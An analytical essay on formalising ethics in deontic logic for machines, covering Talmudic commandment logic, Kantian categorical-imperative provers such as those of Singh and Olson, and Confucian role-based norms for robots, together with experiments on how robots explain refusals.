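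SDL would have trouble with the first level because it uses a single set of ideal worlds. In a later lecture, *Deontic Logic and the Relationship Between Prohibitions and Positive Commandments*, Abraham gives the example of someone who is obliged to eat unleavened bread at Passover but has only grain from the new harvest, which is still forbidden. Nothing this person can do is ideal in both respects. Abraham proposes separate ideal worlds for prohibitions, in which nobody is in a bad state, and for positive commandments, in which everybody is in a good one. He connects this with the medieval commentator Nachmanides, who associated prohibitions with the fear of God and positive commandments with the love of God.

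Two sets of ideal worlds are still not enough, because two prohibitions can also conflict. If a bystander has to break the Sabbath to pull a friend from a river, the prohibition on standing idly by conflicts with the prohibition on work. Abraham concludes that each commandment needs its own set.

This proposal handles genuine dilemmas quite well. One commandment can require *p* and another ¬*p*, and since no world has to be ideal for both, no contradiction results and nothing else follows from the conflict. The proposal also avoids a mistake that Abraham finds in SDL. Jews are obliged to eat on a festival, and anyone who eats a meal has to say grace afterwards. In a world that is ideal in every respect, people therefore say grace on every festival, so SDL makes this an obligation in its own right. But there is no separate commandment to say grace on a festival, and a person who neither eats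 nor says grace has neglected only one commandment. If the rules about eating and grace have different ideal worlds, an obligation to say grace on a festival no longer follows.

Ross's paradox still arises, though, as it does in the logics that rank worlds. Abraham attributes many of SDL's paradoxes to its treating "obligatory" and "forbidden not to" as equivalent. This seems overstated, because one can derive the paradoxes of Ross, Chisholm and Forrester with the obligation operator O alone.

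Abraham describes a procedure that a computer could follow to get from commandments to a ruling. Each commandment can bear on an act in twelve ways, because any of three operators (O_T, F_T and O_D) can apply to the act or to its omission, and each result can be affirmed or denied. The computer would go through all 613 commandments, note which ones apply and look up the combination in a table. Abraham and his colleagues drew up tables for combinations of two, three and four norms. He calls this a toy model. It leaves out rabbinic legislation and considerations such as human dignity, and when he described it, a listener objected that a rabbi weighs these in an actual ruling. He claims that the procedure leaves no contradictions, which is true in the sense that the tables contain an answer for each case, but those answers depend on the legal judgement of whoever fills in the tables.

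Human dignity, which can override some commandments, would also be hard to add because jurists disagree about when it does so. Maimonides and the Rosh, a later authority, differed over whether this depends on the kind of commandment or on whether a person breaks it by acting or by failing to act. A formalisation that recorded only the kind of commandment would implicitly adopt the first view. Abraham's twelve statuses record both the kind of commandment and the way it is broken.

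### The lost handkerchief

Talmudic law also contains recommendations, and the logic expresses them in an unusual way. If you find a monogrammed handkerchief in the street, you are obliged to try to return it, because the owner can be expected to come back for it. The owner of a plain handkerchief will probably have given up on it, so you are not obliged to try to return it, but the Talmud recommends that you do.

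Let *r* stand for "you try to return it". The obligation in the first case is O_T *r*. Abraham, Gabbay and Schild write the recommendation in the second case as ¬¬O_T *r*. In classical logic the two negations cancel, which would make the recommendation an obligation. They therefore use intuitionistic logic, in which a statement implies its double negation but the double negation doesn't generally imply the statement. Roughly, ¬¬O_T *r* means that one can't rule out the obligation, which is weaker than establishing it.

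A two-stage model shows how this is possible. In intuitionistic logic, whatever holds at one stage holds at every later one. A negation ¬*q* holds at a stage if *q* holds neither then nor later. Suppose O_T *r* holds at the second stage but not at the first. The results at the first stage are then as follows.

- O_T *r* does not hold, by assumption.
- ¬O_T *r* does not hold either, because O_T *r* holds later.
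- ¬¬O_T *r* does hold, because ¬O_T *r* holds at neither stage.

The first stage therefore represents the plain handkerchief, and the second represents the monogrammed one. The stages are only a device for interpreting negation, and do not mean that the finder's duty will take effect later. An act that no commandment concerns, such as picking up a leaf, would need a third kind of stage, where O_T holds neither at that stage nor at any later one. Prohibitions work the same way, so ¬¬F_T expresses a weak prohibition, which is advice about what is good in the eyes of God.

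The device needs no new operator, but it can turn ordinary advice into a contradiction. A rabbi might tell the finder of the plain handkerchief, "You are not obliged to return it, but you should." The obvious translation of the first half is ¬O_T *r*, which contradicts the recommendation, ¬¬O_T *r*. The obligation can be left unproved, but on the level of commandments it cannot be denied without giving up the recommendation.

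Abraham, Gabbay and Schild also considered keeping classical logic and adding an operator for explicit permission, so that a weak prohibition would be the absence of a permission. They rejected this partly because the new operator would be independent of the old ones, and so would not show that a recommendation is a weaker form of a particular commandment. They also objected that in the Bible, as they read it, God gives obligations and prohibitions but never says "you are allowed to do this."

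### Is "forbidden" the same as "obligatory not to"?

Ibn Ḥazm's definitions imply that refraining from a forbidden act is obligatory, if refraining is treated as an act of its own. Refraining brings a reward and failing to refrain brings a sanction, which is how he defines "obligatory". The type-theoretic version gives the same result. Its background logic is constructive, like the one used for the Talmud, but it assumes that the person either does the act or omits it, so failing to omit the act amounts to doing it.

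The equivalence does not hold in Talmudic logic, and Abraham's account of the consequences helps to explain why. He says that, as a rule, neglecting a positive commandment brings no punishment and avoiding what is forbidden brings no reward, although neglecting either of two particular positive commandments carries a severe penalty. In Ibn Ḥazm's table, a Talmudic prohibition would fall into an empty cell, with a sanction for doing the act and nothing for omitting it. A positive commandment would fall into the cell for recommended acts, with a reward for doing the act and nothing for omitting it.

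Reward and sanction cannot distinguish a positive commandment, which is binding, from returning a plain handkerchief, which is not, just as they could not distinguish fixed duties from elective ones in Mīmāṃsā. The Talmudic logic instead represents obligation as O_T and recommendation as ¬¬O_T. Since a statement implies its double negation, every obligation is also a recommendation, whereas for Ibn Ḥazm no act is both.

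Abraham believes that the distinction between positive and negative commandments also applies to morality and secular law. He once argued with the legal scholar Alon Harel about whether Israeli law contains any positive commandments. Harel gave the duty to pay taxes as an example. Abraham replied that this is really a prohibition on not paying, since the state punishes people who don't pay and doesn't reward those who do. Harel could not see the difference. The difference is hard to state in a system where every duty rests on a sanction, and Abraham admits that people can hardly feel it in law and morality. But he regards giving to charity, unlike paying taxes, as a positive obligation, in this case a moral one.

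Whether a prohibition is equivalent to a duty to refrain determines how a programmer should store the rules. In Ibn Ḥazm's scheme, every prohibition could be rewritten as a duty to refrain without losing anything. Doing the same to the Torah's commandments would make the prohibition on Sabbath work a duplicate of the commandment to rest. The program would then count one commandment where Maimonides counted two, and it could no longer determine whether a person must spend a fifth of their wealth to comply or all of it.

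## Can Kant's categorical imperative be written as a logic?

Mīmāṃsā authors, Muslim jurists and rabbis all started from norms found in sacred texts. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, looked for a principle from which people could work out their duties by reasoning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, he held that this principle, the categorical imperative, binds all rational agents whatever they desire, and that acting immorally is therefore irrational.

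A machine could follow a stored moral code or run a moral test on each proposed action. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans choose and that formalises a particular ethical code. People have to write that code, including its exceptions. A simple rule against harm, for instance, would stop a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. A moral test instead takes a proposed action and the reason for it, and returns a verdict. If it works, people don't have to give the machine separate rules, such as one against lying.

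### Maxims and contradictions

Kant stated the categorical imperative in several ways. One version, the formula of universal law, requires you to act only on a maxim that you can also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "To get money, I will make a false promise to repay it".

A Kantian logic differs in structure from standard deontic logic (SDL) because a maxim includes a purpose. If one company cuts its pollution out of duty and another does so for publicity, they act on different maxims, but SDL applies its operators only to the action, which is the same. Mīmāṃsā authors also considered what people want, but for them a desire determined which commands applied to a person, whereas Kant's test judges the person's plan for satisfying the desire.

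To run the test, you imagine a world in which everyone acts on your maxim and ask whether you could act on it there without contradiction. The test does not depend on whether you would like that world. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) distinguishes three readings.

| Reading | A maxim fails if, when everyone acts on it, | Example |
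|---|---|---|
| Logical | the action becomes impossible | Nobody can make a false promise, because the practice of promising has collapsed |
| Teleological | the action conflicts with a natural purpose of rational agents | Murder conflicts with the natural purpose of happiness |
| Practical | the action no longer achieves its purpose | A false promise brings in no money, because lenders do not believe it |

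The logical reading has trouble with acts that do not depend on a convention. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible however many mothers did this. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the maxim fails because the mother has to be alive to sleep, and if all mothers did this, her own might have killed her as a baby. This gives the right verdict for an odd reason, since the harm to the children plays no part in it.

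Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading. It is the easiest to formalise, because whether an action still achieves its purpose is a question about cause and effect.

### From proposal to program

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the categorical imperative in 1976, which Olson considers closer to the Golden Rule. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Powers considered three ways in which a machine might apply the imperative. The machine could deduce verdicts directly from facts, reason with commonsense rules that allow exceptions, or revise its maxims to keep them coherent, as people do with their beliefs.

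Powers had already raised a problem for the first option in *Deontological Machine Ethics*. A bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, relates this to Hegel's complaint that Kant's formula is an "empty formalism", and adds that Kant seems to rely on further principles. For example, Kant condemned suicide out of self-love, arguing that the purpose of self-love is to further life. But he might have allowed suicide to save other people, so a machine would need principles with exceptions. Powers did not work out the details. Dyoub and colleagues mention a version written in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can handle exceptions.

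Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, started from a different formula, under which you must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their program uses a causal model that lists the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, and whom each action or consequence affects for better or worse.

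- An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- An action treats someone as a means if something that affects that person helps to bring about a goal.
- An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

A second, broader definition of "means" includes everyone affected by a direct consequence of the action. The two definitions give different results when a runaway tram is diverted from five people towards one. The one person's death does not help to save the five, so that person is a means only under the broader definition.

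Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Everyone ends up happier, but the program forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal and not one of his goals. If he also wants Alice to be happy, the gift is permitted. Similarly, a taxi ride is permitted only if the passenger wants the driver to earn some money. Most formal theories miss this distinction between means and goals. However, a programmer can make an action permissible just by adding an item to the machine's list of goals, even if the machine then behaves exactly as before.

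Lindner and Bentzen also model a false promise, in which Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money. The verdict follows from the model's record that Bob's keeping the money is bad for Alice, and it would be the same if he had stolen the money, because the model doesn't represent the promise. To condemn leaving someone to drown, they had to add a principle requiring the agent to choose the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

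### Lies and jokes in a theorem prover

Singh returned to the formula of universal law and represented a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh added the formula as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's logic in the theorem prover Isabelle. The axiom prohibits any maxim that would no longer be effective if everyone acted on it, where "effective" means that the goal is achieved if and only if the agent acts on the maxim.

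Critics of Kant have argued that a ban on lying would also ban jokes that involve saying something false. Singh's definitions distinguish lies from jokes by their goals. A lie succeeds only if someone believes it, while a joke can amuse people who don't. Singh also assumes that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

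In a harder case, a murderer comes to your door and asks where your friend is. Korsgaard argues that you may lie, because a murderer who conceals his intentions is a liar himself. Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the commonsense assumptions Singh took from Korsgaard are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without reproducing her argument.

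Singh's system passes all eight tests of whether a formalisation behaves as Kantians expect. Kroy's passes two, and Carmo and Jones's logic on its own passes none. Because Singh developed the system against these tests, its score mainly shows that it works as intended. One test requires that obligations never contradict each other. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright similarly argues on Kantian grounds that legal duties should not conflict, and that a logic should expose any conflicts so that people can resolve them, rather than work around them.

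While building the system, Singh found that the axiom leads to contradictions unless it is limited to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" is not well-formed. Singh offers this finding as an example of how automation can lead to philosophical insights.

The published definition is much stronger than this description. It requires "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" and "if the circumstances hold, the agent performs the act" to both be false in every world. An if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the agent never performs the act of a well-formed maxim in any world. This means there is no world in which everyone acts on the maxim, and the claim that it is ineffective in all such worlds is true for lack of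 a counterexample. As written, the axiom would therefore prohibit every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes, which suggests that the proof about jokes rests on inconsistent assumptions.

Singh presumably meant that the circumstances should fail to guarantee the act or the goal in at least one world. This condition would be easy to write, but someone would have to rerun the proofs. A theorem prover can check that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition matches what its author meant.

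### Karli's false promise

Olson published the Formula of the Universal Law Logic in April 2026. Its operators for "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to maxims, which have the form For(action, purpose). A maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from supposing that an agent wills everyone to act on it and wills to act on it themselves. Otherwise it is permissible.

The proof below uses three rules.

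- Consistency: nobody wills something and also wills its opposite.
- Closure: if *p* implies *q*, whoever wills *p* also wills *q*.
- Means: if someone acts on a maxim, the action causes the purpose.

The first two resemble axiom D and the inheritance rule RM, with "wills" in place of "ought".

In Olson's main example, Karli wants to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay some money. Her maxim is

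For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The universal law cannot be that everyone makes a false promise to Jan. Olson therefore replaces each name with a variable. The agent and anyone else named in the purpose become "every agent", while anyone named only in the action becomes "some agent". Karli is the agent, and Jan appears only in the action, so the result is

∀*x*(Wills(*x*, HasTravelMoney(*x*)) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)))

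where ∃ means "for some". In words, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.

Karli also needs to know three facts about her world.

- B1: Someone else wills to have money to travel.
- B2: Promising to repay gets a person money to travel only if the other person believes the promise.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The contradiction then takes eight lines.

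1. Karli wills the universal law. (first part of the test)
2. She wills that somebody makes a false promise. (from 1 and B1, by closure)
3. She wills that nobody believes promises to repay. (from 2 and B3, by closure)
4. She wills that promising to repay does not get anyone money to travel. (from 3 and B2, by closure)
5. She wills that her own false promise does not get her the money. (from 4, since a false promise is a promise)
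6. Karli wills to act on her maxim. (second part of the test)
7. She wills that her false promise gets her the money. (from 6, by means and closure)
8. Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. (by consistency)

Her maxim is therefore impermissible. The proof is clear, but it doesn't need the universal law. Under another of Olson's rules, acting on a maxim includes performing the action, so line 6 implies that Karli wills a false promise, namely her own. Lines 3 to 5 follow from that without line 1 or B1, whatever other people do.

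This happens because B3 makes a single false promise enough to destroy everybody's trust. If the background facts also record that someone has made a false promise, then no promise can bring in money, and the test forbids Karli to borrow even if she intends to repay. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuses, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most borrowers lied, the test would need the universal law again.

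### Murder and indifference

In Olson's second case, Karli wants to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Jan now appears in the purpose as well as the action, so under the universal law, anyone who wants a job over a rival murders that rival. The background facts are that someone else wants this job over Karli, and that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders you. Under the universal law, somebody murders Karli, so her plan fails. The universal law is essential here because nothing in Karli's own plan implies that anyone will murder her.

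In the third case, Karli makes time for leisure by never helping anyone. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But people cannot live without some help from others, so Karli would not be alive to will anything. The maxim conflicts with being alive, which all willing requires, rather than with the maxim's own purpose. Olson uses this difference to separate strict duties, such as never murdering, from wide ones, such as helping somebody at some time.

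Olson then derives that Karli must help someone, but under the formula she must do so in order to have leisure. In this logic, doing something for a purpose is obligatory when not doing it for the same purpose is impermissible. If Karli knows that helping people does not produce leisure, the maxim of helping someone in order to have leisure fails the test too, because acting on it requires the action to cause the purpose. The same maxim is then both obligatory and impermissible, and the logic has no counterpart of axiom D to exclude this.

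### Who supplies the facts?

Olson claims that the logic can judge maxims without built-in moral intuition if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. This is true in the sense that none of the three facts about promising is a moral claim, but they determine the verdict. In a town where people lend only against a pledge such as a watch, B2 is false because the lender doesn't need to believe the promise, so Karli's false promise would pass the test.

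Missing facts matter even more, because a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from it. A machine that has no facts about lending will therefore classify false promises as permissible. Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible unless one can prove it permissible. This does not help, because the logic counts the absence of a contradiction as that proof.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, proposed a related test that makes its dependence on evidence explicit. They write a plan as C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*), meaning that person *x* takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for action A. A person *a* may act on the plan only if

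◇P(C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*)))

Here P means "it is possible that" and ◇ means "*a* can rationally believe that". Suppose you plan to steal a watch from an open display because you want one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches away, and you could no longer get away with it.

In a paper in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker suggests that machine learning could determine whether such a statement is true, which would spare programmers from writing out the facts by hand. But the statement is about a world in which every such customer steals, so the machine would have to predict what shops would do there from data about a world where most customers pay.

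McDonald objects that the test is too narrow. A world in which everyone ignores people in need is possible, as Kant accepted, so indifference passes the test. Olson's third case improves on this because it covers what a person can will as well as what is possible.

### Who describes the action?

The verdict also depends on how someone words the maxim. Olson points out that one could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and the logic might then permit it. Replacing names with variables does not help, because it leaves the description of the action unchanged. Even the word "murder" reflects a judgement that the killing was not, for example, self-defence.

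Kant scholars call one version of this problem the tailoring objection. In Singh's example, a man's maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. The maxim passes the test because very few people have that name. Singh replies that the name is not morally relevant, but admits that the system cannot determine what is.

Singh illustrates this with marriage. If a man's maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him, critics say it fails because there would be no more children if all men married men. Kantians answer that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves. According to Singh, this correction depends on knowing that people generally marry for love. That is truer of some societies than others, and where families arrange marriages for other reasons, a machine with accurate local knowledge might not make the correction. The same test, though meant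 for all rational agents, could then give different answers in different cultures.

Hooker and Kim try to prevent tailoring by requiring the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasons. For example, an ambulance driver might turn on the siren to avoid being late for a meeting with the boss. Few drivers are ever in that position, so the narrow plan passes the test. But if the driver would also use the siren to collect the children from day care, the real reason is that being on time is important, and a plan based on that reason fails the test. The requirement works well against people who misdescribe their own reasons, but it is less useful against a machine programmed to use the siren only for meetings with the boss, because the narrow description is then accurate.

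Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to avoid tailoring, but this also removes legitimate distinctions. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) illustrates them with an example from Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that morality consists of general principles. Causing pain is wrong, but it may not be if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly. Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe object that the categorical imperative can be used to test a finished maxim, but not to decide which of these facts to include in it.

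The Kant scholar Barbara Herman answers that people approach a situation with "rules of moral salience", which they learn as they grow up. These rules draw attention to features such as pain or deception but don't prescribe what to do about them. Sanwoolu prefers an account by Sabina Vaccarino Bremner, in which people use practical judgement to revise their maxims as they notice more about a case. Either answer may rescue Kant's theory for human beings, but both assume that a person has had a moral education before applying the test.

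Sanwoolu thinks that language models could do the equivalent for machines, and in 2024 asked Google's Gemini to judge a man called Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave Harry the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that this maxim failed. When asked for alternatives, it suggested that Harry used the oven because he could not afford a better one, which might pass, or that he was using it only once while working towards something more sustainable, which probably would. Sanwoolu takes this as evidence that Gemini is sensitive to context. It also illustrates the tailoring problem, because Gemini invented different reasons for the same act.

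Olson concedes that describing actions properly probably still takes moral intuition, and claims only that the logic reduces how much of it people have to encode. That seems fair, but most of the hard cases depend on the intuition that remains.

### Rights and divine commands

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth also tried to derive morality from the nature of action. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires, and must therefore grant the same right to every other agent. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe how they reconstructed this argument in Isabelle by combining Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. The second logic suits Gewirth's argument because the argument moves from what "I" must claim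 to what everyone must accept.

Automated provers helped find hidden issues in Gewirth's reasoning. A machine using Olson's logic has to find a new contradiction for each maxim, whereas Gewirth's argument needs checking only once, after which a machine could start from its conclusion. The machine would still have to recognise when an action interferes with someone's freedom or well-being.

Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor have proposed a logic for robots in which God's commands are the explicit source of obligations. Because the logic doesn't derive obligations from reason, it needs no test of what an agent can consistently will, but somebody has to tell the robot what God has commanded. Believers of different faiths would give it different commands, and the robot could reason from any of their lists with the same logic as long as the believers agreed on what a command is.

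## Can duties that depend on roles and relationships be put into a logic?

Kant meant the categorical imperative to apply to all rational agents. But on one reading of Confucius, ethics starts from the duties people have as somebody's daughter, friend, teacher or subordinate.

Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) explain this view for robot designers in *Confucian Robot Ethics*. The Confucian classics name five cardinal relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Each comes with expectations, so calling a man a father implies something about what he should do. People become good by living these roles well, and they learn how through *li*, the rituals and courtesies that their community accepts. They observe how others behave, reflect on whether it accords with *li*, and try to follow *li* in their own relationships. A father, for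 example, learns to be a good father through his dealings with his daughter rather than from a book. Practising *li* both expresses and develops *ren*, usually translated as benevolence or humaneness.

Scholars disagree about whether Confucius's ethics is based on roles. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont have defended this reading in recent decades, while others see him as a deontologist, a virtue ethicist or an ethicist of care. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, prefers virtue ethics and says that getting any rules out of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, requires a liberal interpretation. Role duties aren't exclusive to Confucianism. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, find them in the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who thought that people should use logic to infer what each of their roles requires.

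### The friend and the stranger

In Confucian ethics, someone who sees a friend doing or planning something wrong must remonstrate with them. Suppose Ana tells her friend Ben that she will claim a family dinner as a business expense, and Carl, a stranger, overhears. Ben ought to object, but Carl may object or stay silent.

If *r* stands for "someone objects", O *r* does not say whose duty it is. The formula has to name the person who acts and the person on the receiving end, and its condition has to name the relationship between them. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, use a notation that does both. In it, the duty of friends looks like this:

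plans_wrong(*y*) ∧ Rel(*x*, *y*, Friend, Friend) ⇒ O object(*x*, *y*)

Rel(*x*, *y*, Friend, Friend) means that *x* and *y* have a relationship in which each is a friend. Ben's duty then follows in four lines.

1. plans_wrong(Ana) (fact)
2. Rel(Ben, Ana, Friend, Friend) (fact)
3. The norm above, with Ben as *x* and Ana as *y*
4. O object(Ben, Ana) (from 1, 2 and 3)

No fact like line 2 holds for Carl, so the norm does not apply to him. Under a permissive default, objecting is optional for him. Under a restrictive default, he would need two explicit permissions, one to object and one to keep quiet. If Carl and Ana later become friends, he acquires the same duty as Ben without any change to the norms.

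This is a conditional obligation whose condition mentions a relationship. A Kantian or a utilitarian could also accept that everyone ought to object when a friend plans something wrong. So although the example gives two people different duties, it requires only a language that can mention individuals and their relationships, not a new kind of normative concept.

### Whose duty is it?

In *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, Carmo (2007) represents duties that belong to particular people using an operator E_a, where E_a *p* means that person *a* brings it about that *p*. A personal duty is then written O E_a *p*, and a personal prohibition is written O ¬E_a *p*.

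With these definitions, being forbidden to bring something about is no longer the same as being obliged to prevent it. Let *p* stand for "the baby is awake". A visitor is forbidden to wake the baby, written O ¬E_a *p*. The babysitter has a stronger duty to keep the baby asleep, written O E_a ¬*p*. SDL writes both as O ¬*p*. Carmo does not regard the loss of interdefinability as a problem, and it is an advantage for role duties because the visitor and the babysitter have different duties.

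The inheritance rule RM causes more trouble. If a salesperson makes a customer sign a contract, it follows that the customer signs it. By RM, a salesperson's duty to make the customer sign would therefore give the customer a duty to sign. Similarly, if a goalkeeper keeps the ball out, no striker has put it in, so the goalkeeper's duty to keep it out would forbid the striker to score. People in different roles often have conflicting aims, and a logic of roles has to allow this. Carmo proposes weakening O so that RM no longer holds, which can be done with neighbourhood semantics.

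One person can also have several roles. In Carmo's example, a company's administrator may drive the company car on duty but not on holiday. If there is an accident, who pays for the damage probably also depends on whether the administrator was on duty. Carmo therefore extends the action operator to include the role in which a person acts. Abstracts listed by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, describe how Carmo and Olga Pacheco developed this idea into a model of organisations, and how Pacheco used it to analyse delegation, in which one agent transfers obligations or permissions to another. This logic of roles is richer than the one in the example of Ben and Ana, but it was designed for companies and contracts, not for Confucian ethics.

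### When roles conflict

Suppose Ana is also Ben's supervisor, and subordinates must not criticise their supervisors in front of others. Ben then ought to object as her friend but must not object as her subordinate. Both norms apply, so the logic also needs priorities among roles.

The tradition gives some guidance but no complete ranking of roles. Liu points out that, for Confucius, a minister's loyalty includes advising the ruler and is not blind obedience. This suggests that Ben should speak up, perhaps once the others have left. Epictetus ranked the role of human being above local roles such as citizen or sibling. Korsgaard allows people to renounce a role that makes their duties conflict, but not the role of rational human being.

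The philosopher Christine Swanton points out that a role can be bad even if a community approves of it, and no ranking of roles can solve this problem. A lookout for a gang of burglars might perform that role faithfully and have no other role that conflicts with it. Swanton concludes that virtues are more fundamental than roles. A programmer who disagrees still needs a standard outside the list of roles to decide which ones belong on it.

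### A program that checks roles

Wen and colleagues describe their system as the first computational approach to centre moral reasoning and communication on relational roles. It stores relationships as a graph, in which each point is a person or robot and each line carries a label for the pair of roles they play. One of its norms says that teachers should not give students answers during an exam:

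taking_exam(*y*) ∧ Rel(*x*, *y*, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F give_answer(*x*, *y*)

Suppose a student called Jesse asks a robot teacher for the answer to question 7. The program searches its norms for prohibitions on giving Jesse an answer. For each one, it checks whether its database contains the matching facts, in this case that Jesse is taking an exam and that the robot is Jesse's teacher. It returns every prohibition whose facts it finds, and a template turns the result into a spoken refusal. The researchers wrote the norms in Prolog, a logic programming language.

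The formalism is sound but limited. Its notation can express obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but the published algorithm searches only for prohibitions. It would miss Ben's duty to object unless somebody rewrote that duty as a ban on keeping quiet. It also has no way to rank one norm above another. If Ben were a robot with both roles, the program would find the ban on criticising a supervisor and miss the duty to a friend, so the prohibition would win although nobody had decided that it should.

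Another weakness of the exam norm is that it binds only teachers. A robot that was Jesse's friend would pass the check and could hand over the answer, unless someone had written a second norm for friends. Many duties that people learn in a role also hold outside it, so a designer who attaches every norm to a role has to remember to write separate norms for those other cases.

### Robots with duties but no rights

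The larger proposals are written in prose, not formal logic. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers choose a set of cardinal relationships for robots, such as supervisor and subordinate, owner and owned, adept and novice, teammates, and friends. This choice affects behaviour because a robot that counts as a friend will have to object to wrongdoing more often, and perhaps more bluntly. Zhu and colleagues also want designers to ask what kind of person someone is becoming through daily contact with a robot. A companion robot that never contradicts its owner would fail this test, even if it was polite.

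Liu offers seven rules for robots. The first is that a robot must "first and foremost fulfil its assigned role", and the second is that it should not impose on people what they would least want if it has other options. The last requires it to help people who are trying to become better, as long as this doesn't break the first two, and to refuse to help with evil projects. Filial piety, the devotion of children to parents, is central to Confucian ethics, but Liu leaves it out because a robot devoted exclusively to its designer could be dangerous.

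Under these rules, a robot's duty depends on its role even in the trolley problem, the case of the runaway tram. Liu's robot should divert the tram towards the one person if it is the driver or a railway worker, but do nothing if it is only passing by. Liu also says that a self-driving car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus, because its role is to keep its driver safe. But a manufacturer could equally describe the car's role as getting everyone on the road home safely. Because the rules rank the role first, whoever defines the role decides in advance what the car should do.

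Tae Wan Kim, who proposed the universalisation test with Hooker, has made a different use of Confucianism with Alan Strudler. In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) summarises their case for giving robots role obligations instead of rights. They think rights are adversarial, since people invoke them against each other, whereas role obligations encourage teamwork. A basketball player who fails to pass to an open teammate lets the whole team down, and teammates can complain without having a right to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly damages a robot fails in a shared project without violating any right of the robot's.

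This explains quite well what goes wrong inside a team. It is much less help to a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, who has no role in the team and would be better served by a right. Kim and Strudler accept that individual rights are still needed outside communities that work like teams.

One can also assign the duties to the company behind the machine. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, the duties that the law imposes on people entrusted with someone else's interests. These duties hold whether or not the user is harmed. Here too the duty comes from a relationship, but a developer is easier to hold to account than a robot.

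None of these proposals includes a logic. Researchers in Confucian machine ethics have formalised only a format for norms and a check for prohibitions. They leave the choice and ranking of roles, the practice of *li* and the growth of character to future work.

### What happened when robots talked about roles

Much of the experimental work concerns what robots say. In an early study, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways for a robot instructor to refuse to help someone cheat. The robot either appealed to a norm by asking "Wouldn't that be cheating?" or appealed to its role by asking "Would a good instructor do that?" In the preliminary results, people thought that robots that gave the second reply fulfilled their roles better. But the researchers found no evidence that this reply made anyone more mindful or self-reflective, the effect they most wanted on Confucian grounds.

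Wen and colleagues later tested refusals generated by their program. They recruited 120 people online and showed each of them four short videos in which a robot refused a request. The robot either gave no reason or mentioned the context, its role, or both. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions and how intelligent it seemed. Giving any reason was better than giving none on nearly every measure. The most effective reason depended on the robot's role.

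| Robot's role | Request it refused | What increased trust in its reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | telling its supervisor to take out the rubbish | mentioning the role |
| Teacher | giving an exam answer | mentioning the context |
| Teammate | fetching a toolbox that a teammate was using | mentioning either |
| Friend | hiding a meeting from a friend | neither made a difference |

Wen and colleagues reject hierarchy as the explanation for this pattern. People did not object to the robot teacher mentioning its role as long as it also mentioned the exam. Some reasons were probably just uninformative. A robot that won't give Riley a task "because I'm in the workplace" makes little sense to someone who does not know that Riley is its supervisor. Each role also came with only one request, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from that of the request.

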